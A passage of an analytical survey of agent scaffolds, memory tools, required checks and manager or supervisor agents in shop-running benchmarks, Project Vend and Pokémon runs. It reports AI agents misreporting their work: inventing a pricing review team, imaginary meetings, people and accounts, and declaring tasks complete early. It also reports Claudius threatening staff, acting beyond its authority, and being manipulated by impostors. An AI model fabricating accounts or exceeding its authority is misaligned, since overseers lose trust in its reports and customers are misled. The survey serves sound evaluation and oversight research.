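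| GPT-5.2 | 81.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 |

Zhang and colleagues write that their framework consistently outperforms the others on core metrics, but for survival that is true of only one model in the table. Across all eight models, agents survived an average of 56.0 days with the new framework and 51.0 with day-level Reflection. Five models lasted longer with the new framework and three lasted longer with Reflection. If the two frameworks were equally good, chance would produce an average gap that large about one time in ten.

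The number of runs is also unclear. The paper reports three per model, but three whole numbers can't average 54.25 days. GPT-5.2's average equals its maximum under every framework, which suggests that it ran only once with each. The 17-day advantage over day-level Reflection with GPT-5.2, the largest in the study, may therefore be the difference between two single runs.

A hand-written policy with access to hidden information lasted 180 days, while the longest agent run in this comparison, by Grok 4.1 Fast, lasted 88. The store opens with 10,000 in cash and pays 250 a day in rent, so an agent that sold nothing would last about 45 days. The average agent lasted only slightly longer than that, and Qwen-235B did worse under both frameworks it was tested with.

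Another problem is that survival in this store depends on solvency as well as coherence. Agents with the new framework earned 23% more per day than those with day-level Reflection, and because the store closes when the money runs out, higher daily earnings keep it open longer. Even if the five-day improvement is real, it could come from higher earnings rather than longer coherence.

Errors also persisted in the written strategy. Zhang and colleagues found 14 product codes that didn't exist in the store but kept appearing in the agents' daily strategies. A program that compared each code with the catalog would have caught all of them.

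Zhang, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) published a revised *RetailBench* with newer models and a different store, and without their own framework. It uses ReAct, Reflection and Plan-and-Act. Two of the seven runs it reports lasted the full 180 days, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Plan-and-Act and GPT-5.5 with ReAct. Kimi K2.6 lasted 130 days, and the other four runs lasted 58 to 73. The store opens with enough cash to cover 50 days of rent.

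These results can't show which framework is better, because the paper reports only the longest run for each model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's longest run used Plan-and-Act, but the paper doesn't report how much earlier the model's runs with the other frameworks ended. GPT-5.5 was run only with ReAct because of cost. That run shows that a strong model can keep the store open for 180 days without a special planning framework.

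Both surviving agents finished below the store's starting 30,000. GPT-5.5 ended with a net worth of 24,351 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 10,121, while a scripted policy that could see hidden supplier quality reached 131,510. The agents in the seven reported runs ordered or repriced between one and eight products a day, against 38 for the script. A framework can make an agent plan every morning, but this won't help much if the plan leaves out most of the products. Across all the agents' runs, they chose the cheapest supplier for 56% of order lines and the best one for 22%, although poor suppliers led to more returns and worse reviews.

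### A year under Claude Code

Newer results from a simulated clothing store look much better. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tested seven models nine times each over a simulated year. The models ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with context summarization. Scores range from 0 to 1, with 70% for profit, 20% for shipping on time and handling returns, and 10% for attendance. An agent must match the best of several scripted managers to get full marks for profit.

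Four models averaged between 0.966 and 0.976, so they earned about as much as the best script, or more. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 0.862, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.783 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.496. On shorter tasks of 30 to 45 days, run in the open-source scaffold goose, no model averaged above 0.700.

The improvement may not be due to Claude Code, because most of the shorter tasks included a crisis, such as a failed supplier or a sudden drop in demand, and the full year had none. The reasoning settings also differed. Raghuvanshi and colleagues say they can't isolate the scaffold's effect, though they suspect it matters. The choice of store seems to matter at least as much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score here but the lowest net assets in MerchantBench under both scaffolds.

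A few runs failed badly. In four of its nine attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a nonexistent background process was running the store. It used Claude Code's scheduling tool to wait for that process and scored about 0.1, the same as a script that runs every day but takes no action. It averaged 0.799 in the other five attempts, so its overall score of 0.496 is not typical of either group. GPT-5.6 Sol once declared the store complete on day 185 of 365 and stopped.

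No model missed a turn in the shorter tasks. The longer job may have led to these failures, or Claude Code may have contributed by giving the agent a convenient way to wait. Running the full year in goose would help distinguish these explanations. In the meantime, a developer could set the program to block waits while customers' orders are unshipped.

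## Customer records, cost data and required checks in a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tried records and checks of this kind in a real shop. Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had an agent called Claudius run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The store lost money in its first phase. For the second, the developers gave Claudius customer records, cost data and a procedure for quoting prices, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. They also changed the model twice, so it is hard to say how much any of the tools helped.

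### A shopkeeper with a notebook

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. It could search the web and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler. Because the shop's full history would not have fit in the context window, Claudius had tools for keeping notes, such as its current balance and projected cash flow.

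Anthropic reports that Claudius lost money in several ways. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also handed out discount codes to customers who pressed for them and gave some items away. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

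The notes didn't stop Claudius from repeating mistakes. An employee asked why the shop had a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius conceded the point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic doesn't say whether the plan was in the notes. A better memory tool might have helped if the plan was missing, but Claudius may also have recorded it and then either not read it or given in to the next customer.

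On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't do that, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

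Claudius recovered after noticing that the date was April 1. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, where security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

By the definitions used for Vending-Bench, this was a false belief followed by a recovery, and it did little commercial damage. But it shows a risk of relying on notes, because any person or model who read them later would have taken the invented meeting for a real event. A log that software fills in from actual messages could not have contained the meeting.

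### What the developers changed

Anthropic concluded from the first phase that Claudius needed better tools and more careful prompts. It made six changes to the shop's records and procedures:

- **Customer records.** Claudius got a customer relationship management system (CRM), the kind of database that sales departments use to track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Anthropic had proposed one after the first phase, in which learning and memory were major problems.
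- **Purchase costs.** The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, to make it less likely to sell stock at a loss. This works for cans in the fridge. A special order has no purchase cost until somebody buys it.
- **Web browsing.** Claudius could already search the web, but now it could also open suppliers' websites, check prices and delivery information, and compare suppliers. The earlier quotes for metal cubes had involved no research at all.
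- **Payment before ordering.** A new tool created payment links, so that Claudius could collect the money before it ordered anything. Anthropic wanted to protect it from customers who didn't pay. A link from a tool should also prevent payments to an invented account.
- **Reminders.** Claudius could set reminders for itself. Anthropic doesn't tie this tool to a particular failure, but a reminder might have brought back the Irn-Bru request.
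- **A check before quoting.** In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. It now had to look into both with its research tools before it replied.

It's unclear how strictly the last of these was enforced. Anthropic writes that it forced Claudius to follow procedures, but the method it describes is prompting, and a model can skip an instruction in its prompt. The purchase had a stricter check, because Claudius couldn't pay suppliers and a person had to be involved before any money went out.

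### Fewer loss-making weeks, for several possible reasons

Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on, and it counts the enforced procedures among the most effective changes. Quoted prices tended to rise and quoted waits got longer, but both were more realistic. A working check should affect quotes directly, so these changes are more persuasive evidence that the procedures worked than the profits are, though Anthropic gives no figures for quotes before and after.

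Anthropic's profit chart marks when Claudius got the customer records, when a second machine opened in San Francisco, and when machines opened in New York and London. In the caption, Anthropic credits the changes to the setup as a whole with stabilizing the business and eventually improving it. The phases aren't clearly separated, because the developers kept adjusting the system throughout. Even a jump in profit right after Claudius got the customer records would therefore be weak evidence that the records helped.

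Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the customer records, cost data and required checks. Claudius moved from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The developers rewrote its prompts, which Anthropic says helped with unwise discounts, and added a manager agent and a merchandise agent. The staff grew tired of pressing for deals. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to put logos on tungsten cubes, which made it much easier to sell some of them at a profit. Anthropic didn't test any of these changes separately.

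The new locations also affect the measure, because the chart combines profits from all locations. Suppose one machine earns an average of $50 a week, with a standard deviation of $100. If its weekly profits follow a bell curve, it loses money in about 31% of weeks. Four such machines that vary independently together average $200 a week, with a standard deviation of $200, so their combined profit is negative in about 16% of weeks. Opening three more machines would roughly halve the number of losing weeks even if the agent's decisions did not improve.

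Andon Labs gives more credit to the models. In a post summarized in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), the company links the shop's profits to better models and says that by the end of 2025 the best ones could run a vending machine profitably. This is compatible with Anthropic's view of procedures, because a newer model may be better at following a procedure that Sonnet 3.7 would have skipped half the time.

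A developer with the old chat logs could separate the effect of the model from that of the check fairly easily. They could give the first-phase requests to Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, each with and without the check, and count the quotes below cost. This wouldn't capture long negotiations, but it would measure the problem the check was supposed to fix.

The profits also don't show that Claudius stayed coherent for longer. It had kept trading in the first phase too, but made bad deals. In the second phase it still needed a lot of human support, including help getting out of awkward situations with customers, so we don't know how long it would have lasted alone. Its output seems to have improved, with fewer false beliefs about prices and delivery times.

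### Onions, impostors and other tricks

Claudius improved mostly at ordinary trading. It became reliable at finding products, setting prices that left a margin and completing sales with honest customers, but customers who wanted to fool it still could.

One engineer asked the shop's agents to agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. The agents looked up wholesale prices, found they ranged from $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and proposed $0.65 for 400 pounds, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

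The agents researched the price adequately, consulting suppliers and choosing the middle of the range, but the procedure did not require them to check whether the shop could legally make the deal.

Other tricks relied on claims that Claudius couldn't verify or didn't try to verify. During a vote on a name for the manager agent, an employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius believed it without evidence. It eventually announced that a staff member named Mihir was now the actual CEO, and the people overseeing the project had to intervene. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

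Better records of past orders would have done little to prevent any of this. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems come from training models to be helpful, which led Claudius to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The tricks also make the drop in discounts harder to interpret, since Anthropic says staff stopped pushing for discounts largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try to manipulate both versions of the shop.

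### Andon Labs' other machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. By August 2025 the machines, run by agents using six models, had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods to over 500 people. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4 made some of the worst decisions. Claudius also used that model in its second phase, so switching to it evidently wasn't enough. The comparison is loose, since Andon Labs doesn't list the tools each agent had.

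One Sonnet 4 agent launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold store credit for $1 per $50 of credit. A customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let the customer pay with the new credit.

When someone asked the agent whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, it calculated that the Happy Hour orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and had brought in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then canceled them. Andon Labs also found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped counteract exploitative requests. These are rough before-and-after observations, but the reminders came from people who had already seen that something was wrong.

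The best evidence for a required check comes from purchases, where human review worked even after customers had fooled the agents. The Slack connection originally showed agents only a user's name, so some customers copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to approve the final purchase. Human review also blocked an email in which an agent tried to license algorithms from MIT for a customer who pretended to have $1 million.

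When a person must approve an agent's actions, some of the work moves back to the staff, and the agent has to wait for them. Once, when Andon Labs was slow to handle some refunds, an agent treated the delay as a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its records with meaningless notes and tasks.

### Larger businesses in 2026

The vending business seems to have kept improving. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it became boring. After a year, he doubted that humans could do much better. He gave no figures, and his company has an interest in the machine being seen as a success.

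Andon Labs' newer businesses have done worse. In April 2026 it put one agent in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and another in charge of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café's first two weeks positively. According to technews, both businesses were losing money by September and had high rents and staff wages to pay. Andon Labs says they improve with each better model but hasn't published a comparison.

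In December 2026, Andon Labs had three newer models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each start five companies with $1,000 apiece and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The companies made 12 sales in total, and all of them lost money (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). Astra's companies lost the least, $89 on average, but sold nothing.

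Three days is too short to expect much profit from a new company or to see an agent break down. But the ranking shows that profit is a poor measure of coherence, because an agent can limit its losses by doing very little. None of these tests compared a business before and after a single change to the scaffold.

### Why a check may work where a record doesn't

Andon Market is a clearer example of a record that existed but had little effect. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna, the agent that runs the shop, dealt with an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months it gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no action on the employee's contract. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether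 the employee was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

According to TechFeed, the policy called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal after further ones. Luna had logged only 6 of the 17 late arrivals and did not use those records. Andon Labs regards this as typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions but are bad at retaining knowledge for long periods and acting on it unprompted.

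Experience in these shops suggests that a check at the moment of decision can work where a passive record fails. A record helps only if the agent consults it, and an agent that tends to please customers may not. A check before quoting makes the lookup part of answering, before a bad price reaches the customer. It also gets a current price from a supplier, so it doesn't depend on the agent's earlier notes.

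This is an inference, because neither company gave one agent a passive record and another a check with the same information. Luna's case doesn't settle it, since asking whether an employee is still a good fit hints at the answer. Tests by Zhuang and colleagues offer some support, because forcing a memory search just before certain actions improved results with the same memory system. The Happy Hour sale is also consistent with it. Andon Labs sends its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, which apparently didn't prevent the sale, but one pointed question about its finances led the agent to cancel the orders.

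A check can fail if the information it relies on is wrong. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to Vendo, another Andon Labs agent. Lichtenberg reports that with dozens of orders open at once, Vendo lost track of several and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then rushed to order everything the night before the event. Checking for supplier receipts would have exposed the false entries, which a check of Vendo's notes would have missed.

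An agent's claim that a check took place isn't reliable either. Andon Labs asked an agent running gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, who made sure its prices were fair. The agent invented a four-person pricing team, with names and job titles, and said at least two of them reviewed every change. Developers have to look for the tool calls in the log to know whether an agent followed a procedure.

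For Luna, the program could take arrival times from the employees' time clock. After the third late arrival in 30 days, it could add the attendance rule to the prompt and require a decision before Luna publishes the next schedule.

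## Adding a manager agent or a specialist agent

A rule, such as one about late arrivals, works only if someone thought of it in advance. Customers keep making requests that no rule covers, and a second agent could judge those. This manager agent would keep track of the shop's targets, decide on exceptions such as discounts, and look for mistakes that the first agent has stopped noticing. If a customer spends 40 messages arguing for a free drink, those arguments fill the shop agent's context window, while the manager might see only the request.

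After Anthropic added a manager agent to Project Vend, the shop largely continued to be generous to customers, but in different ways. Controlled experiments from 2026 had more encouraging results, though their supervisors had a narrower job.

### Seymour Cash

Anthropic named the manager Seymour Cash and made it the CEO of Claudius's shop. Cash had a tool for setting goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents, where they also discussed strategy.

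In one message, Cash praised Claudius for $408.75 of revenue, about twice the target. It then required the CEO's approval for every financial decision and banned prices that left a margin below 50%. Cash also reported that the shop had made $2,649.20 toward a quarterly goal of $15,000, leaving a gap of $12,287.25, but the correct gap was $12,350.80. The error is small, but using a spreadsheet would have prevented it, and a manager that calculates figures in chat messages can end up basing decisions on wrong ones.

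### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Anthropic wanted the manager, Cash, to stop Claudius from handing out discounts and free items so readily. After Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, roughly 89% of the total.

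This is the clearest case in Project Vend of a failure shifting from one form to another. A refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it, so a shop can make fewer concessions and still lose more money. Suppose the shop used to give 50 discounts a month at $3 each and 10 refunds at $15 each, for a total cost of $300. If it gave 10 discounts and 30 refunds with the manager, it would make 40 concessions instead of 60, but they would cost $480.

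More generally, let D, G, R and C be what discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits cost the shop each month before the manager arrived. If the average cost of each kind stays the same, the monthly total changes by

2R + C − 0.8D − 0.5G

In the example, D and R are both $150 and the other two are zero, so the total rises by $180. If only discounts and refunds are counted, the manager raises the total whenever refunds originally cost more than 40% as much as discounts. Anthropic didn't publish the volumes or amounts needed to calculate the actual total, but it says the shop may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

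Some of the extra refunds may have been justified. A shop that sells more or has an unreliable supplier will owe more refunds, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of refunds per order. The developers also changed the models and prompts during this phase. But Anthropic says the refunds and credits replaced discounts, which is hard to explain by late deliveries alone.

A developer could prevent this by having the program add up all concessions, whatever the agents call them, and block any more once the week's total reaches a limit. Replacing a discount with a refund would then use up the limit faster.

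### Overnight conversations and a newsroom trial

The two agents sometimes talked to each other all night. In one exchange, which had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes by Cash's count, Cash declared "eternal transcendence" and Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement. Both had drifted from the goal and kept congratulating each other.

The manager's channel made this kind of breakdown possible because two agents in a channel can each treat the other's last message as something that needs an answer. An agent that runs a shop alone has little to respond to at 3 a.m. Claudius also listed 27 notes "chronicling" the journey. If it did save them, the nonsense could have reappeared in its later prompts.

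Anthropic says Cash performed poorly because the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and so shared many weaknesses. It compares the overnight talk to a "spiritual bliss" pattern it had already described in Claude 4 models. Firmer prompting later solved some of Cash's problems, including the nightly rambling, but Anthropic gives no before-and-after counts. Closing the channel outside business hours would be a more predictable fix and would also save tokens.

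Anthropic then took the experiment to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters could try to manipulate the shop. Futurism's *King Claudius* describes a shopkeeper agent with Seymour Cash as its CEO and reports that the team ended the trial after three weeks. Anthropic says the reporters found creative ways to get free items. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at more than $1,000, but this AI-generated summary covers offices as well as newsrooms, so the figure may include losses from other machines.

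The reporters tried the shop both with and without its second-phase changes, but Anthropic doesn't report separate results that would allow a useful comparison. Even if it did, reporters who had learned to fool Claudius when it worked without Cash would have had an advantage when they faced the two together.

### Would a different model catch more?

Shared blind spots can cancel most of the benefit of having a second agent review decisions. Suppose a shop agent makes 100 bad decisions. If its manager overlooks 30% of them at random, 30 get through. Now suppose 60 of the 100 come from an eagerness to please that the manager shares. If the manager approves all 60 and overlooks 30% of the other 40, a total of 72 get through.

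Models from different developers also make similar mistakes, so using a manager from another developer may only partly help. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These are older models, and forecasting differs from approving refunds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, which supports mixing developers. It also finds more overlap between more accurate models, so the benefit of mixing could shrink as models improve.

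*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30. One review by that model in a fresh session and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by that model. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

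But the different model may simply have been a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap outside model, did no better than the same-model reviewer.

Song's results also cast some doubt on the idea that a manager helps just by having a clean context window. The same model had an F1 score of 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a new session and 27.1% when it reviewed it in the session that produced the work, a difference that could easily be due to chance. F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The comparison is rough because Song excluded one same-session run whose origin was uncertain, and the reviewer in the new session didn't see the original request.

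*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that changing which model reviewed code mostly changed how strict the review was. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven were lenient, including all four Claude models, and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The paper scores each reviewer with Youden's J, the share of wrong code it rejected minus the share of correct code it rejected. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that ignores the code scores 0. None of the ten models scored above 0.15.

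By the same measure, the final check in Zhang and colleagues' customer-service experiment scored about 0.43, so reviewers aren't always this poor. But a developer who replaces a lenient manager with a strict one may only get fewer bad refunds at the expense of more angry customers. It makes sense to test a candidate manager on an equal number of good and bad old requests before giving it any authority. Cash approved 89% of requests, but Anthropic doesn't say how many deserved approval, so we can't tell from that rate how well it judged them.

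### Supervisors that can replace one action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides the best evidence for adding a manager. Its worker agents do back-office tasks for a simulated online retailer. In one kind of task, the worker must calculate compensation for late deliveries while avoiding an outdated policy, orders that don't qualify, and a customer with a similar name. The failed runs averaged 66 steps.

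A supervisor follows each run without knowing how it will end. Before every action that can't be undone, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email, it can let the action through or replace it with another. It can step in only once per run, and the worker then continues alone.

To measure the effect of the supervisor's intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before it. They let the worker continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. The difference in success rates is the supervisor's effect, excluding successes the worker would have had anyway on a second try.

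They did this with 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success:

| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs (points) | False alarms in 25 good runs | Output tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 1,008 |

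The supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs. Their false alarms did almost no harm, since the worker usually completed the task anyway. These are large gains from a single action. In a shop, a supervisor like this might have stopped a refund for the wrong amount.

The gains apply only to runs that were likely to fail. The workers failed outright in 124 of their 792 first attempts (about 16%). If a supervisor rescued 40% of these failures, overall success would rise by about six percentage points. Canale and Soulis also kept only failures that the worker tended to repeat, so their supervisors may do better or worse on one-off failures.

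Their results also complicate Anthropic's explanation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the two best supervisors, although the same model had produced 41 of the 62 failures as the worker. So a model can catch many of its own mistakes. However, the worker had run with its reasoning turned off, while the supervisor reasoned at maximum effort before each decision. The worker might have avoided some of the mistakes without a second agent if it had reasoned before each refund, but Canale and Soulis didn't test that.

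Seymour Cash had a harder job in some ways. Customers were trying to cheat the shop, whereas the retailer's workers made honest mistakes. Cash also exchanged messages with Claudius, while the supervisors could affect a worker only through the action they chose. Canale and Soulis removed free-text explanations from that action so that a supervisor's advice couldn't affect the measurement. This would also have prevented all-night conversations like the one between Cash and Claudius.

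A model that is good at explaining failures isn't necessarily good at preventing them. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw a whole failed run and knew it had failed, its corrections raised success by 45.2 points. As a live supervisor on the same runs, it raised success by 30.6 points. It tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions made the worker read something, such as a policy or an order, but left the decision to the worker. The other supervisors did this less than half the time and more often corrected the action itself. The agents that ignored their own notes in YC-Bench suggest that an agent can read the right document and still issue the wrong refund.

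### Supervisors on coding tasks

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PILOT in the Loop*, tested a scaffold in which a worker agent sends questions and progress reports to a supervisor, which can redirect or stop the worker mid-task. The same model plays both roles. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scaffold averaged 71.6% with two open-weight models, against 66.3% for Pi, the single-agent scaffold it builds on. It also beat Pi by 4.4 points on one set of software repair tasks, but was level with it on another.

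In one run, the worker had to write a program that could beat five others in a programming game. It spent more than 20 minutes adjusting one type of program and kept getting ties. The supervisor, which is meant to catch this kind of loop, told it to stop, find a published program and test that against the actual opponents. The worker then passed.

Xiao and colleagues read the logs of the successful runs and credited the supervisor's corrections for 2.3% of the successes with GLM-5.1 and 10.6% with Kimi-K2.6. Those are about 1.7% and 7.6% of all attempts. With GLM-5.1, the scaffold beat Pi by 6.2 percentage points, so most of that gain must have come from something else, such as extra model calls, a cleaner context window for the worker, or luck. With Kimi-K2.6, the lead was 4.4 points, which the corrections could fully explain. Each task had a three-hour limit, but Xiao and colleagues report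 no comparison at equal token use.

They didn't try different models in the two roles. Wu and colleagues did in their experiment with reminders, but the stronger model did better alone on customer service. None of these experiments compares a same-model supervisor with an equally capable one from another developer, and none lasts for weeks. The experiments show that supervisors can rescue individual tasks, but not whether a manager keeps a business coherent for longer.

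### Clothius and the division of work

Claudius's other new colleague, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise. It had its own tools, including one for placing a customer's image on a product. Anthropic considers Clothius a more successful addition than Cash, partly because the roles were clearly separate and Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks.

Clothius's branded stress balls were the shop's best-selling custom product, with a margin of more than 40% according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Hats with the shop's own name on them sold at a 50% loss. If Cash's 50% margin rule applied to the hats, nobody enforced it, but a price check in the ordering tool would have done so.

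The merchandise profits are an output gain, since the shop had a new line of products to sell. Clothius may also have helped Claudius keep track of its orders by taking the design work out of its context window, but Anthropic didn't measure that.

Experiments on other tasks support Anthropic's point about separate roles. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in which a lead agent divides the work and combines the results. The single agents got extra steps to make up for the team's additional workers. In financial analysis, teams scored 0.63 on average and single agents 0.35, because different agents could research different parts of a question at once. In a Minecraft crafting task, teams averaged only 0.28, compared with 0.57 for single agents. On ordinary office tasks, the two scored about the same.

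The logs show that the crafting teams did badly because they used up their steps on messages about how to split the work. They assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The best models in this study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of today's models are stronger, so fewer tasks may now benefit from a team.

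Selling T-shirts and selling soft drinks are easy to split between agents, because the price of a cola doesn't depend on the design of a shirt. Andon Labs has since divided work that is more closely connected. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' newer businesses each have a lead agent acting as CEO, with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. If a supplier cancels a delivery, the agent that writes to customers has to find out before it promises a date. A shared order list that the program updates from suppliers' emails would be safer than relying on one agent to tell another.

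## Scaffolds in long game runs, including scaffolds that rewrite themselves

Runs of Pokémon games last much longer than any of the experiments in which agents run businesses. Since 2025, developers have had agents play these games for weeks at a time, at first with scaffolds that people wrote and adjusted, and later with scaffolds that the agent revises as it plays. Revising its own scaffold helped a strong model play much more efficiently but made a weak one play worse. There is little evidence so far that self-revision keeps agents coherent for longer, partly because much of the help these scaffolds give is with reading the screen and navigating.

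### Why researchers use Pokémon

In a Pokémon game, the player explores a region, catches creatures and trains them to fight. Later steps depend on earlier ones. In Pokémon Red, for example, a tree blocks the way to one of the gyms, and the player can cut it down only after finding the captain of a ship in the harbor. A full game can take an agent more than 100,000 turns, and an agent that forgets why it boarded the ship can go days without making progress.

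Gym badges and other milestones make it easy to tell when an agent progressed. The game also continues after a defeat, whereas a simulated shop closes when it goes bankrupt. Researchers can therefore leave the run going and see whether a stuck agent recovers.

Pokémon is an imperfect test of coherence because it also tests vision. An agent that seems stuck in a loop, walking into the same wall for 200 steps, may have a sound plan but be unable to see the door. A tool that shows it the door will get it to the next badge sooner without making it more coherent. Only help with memory and planning bears directly on coherence, so it matters whether a scaffold provides that or help with vision.

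### What the first scaffolds supplied

Two livestreams made Pokémon games a popular test in 2025. In Claude Plays Pokémon, Anthropic's model played Pokémon Red, and in Gemini Plays Pokémon, by independent developer Joel Zhang, Google's model played the nearly identical Pokémon Blue.

Claude received a screenshot, its location, the state of its team and a list of the tiles it could walk on. It also had a pathfinding tool, summaries of its history and a knowledge base where it could store facts.

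Zhang describes Gemini's scaffold in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). The scaffold drew a grid over each screenshot and added data from the game's memory, such as the player's position. It also kept a text map that filled in as Gemini explored. About every 100 actions, a summary replaced the older messages. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the last 100 actions and suggested next steps, though its advice was often wrong. Two more instances planned routes through mazes and solved boulder puzzles. According to Google's description, reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the system prompt also instructed Gemini to explore.

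Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, evidently without a scratchpad, since a tool for writing notes was still on Zhang's list of possible additions in June. The text map partly served the same purpose, because it recorded where the agent had been and what was there.

The blog post *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's finding that Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. PC Gamer reports that when its in-game team was low on health, Gemini reasoned less well and sometimes stopped using its pathfinder tool for long stretches.

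An anonymous developer who ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in essentially the same scaffold concluded that memory was a smaller problem than vision and navigation. *Research Notes* describes all three models searching for a staircase where there was only a bed or a plant. Marking impassable tiles in red helped, though the models still tried to walk through them.

The developer also let the models attach permanent labels to places on the map. This stopped Claude from forgetting where the Pokémon Center was, but an occasional wrong label could distract a model for hundreds of actions. A critic that gave hints did more good than harm, though it sometimes repeated the main agent's false beliefs. o3 had the best recall of its own history, but this hurt its play. After getting the position of some objects slightly wrong, it kept searching the wrong spot for hundreds of actions, even though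 the screen showed that nothing was there.

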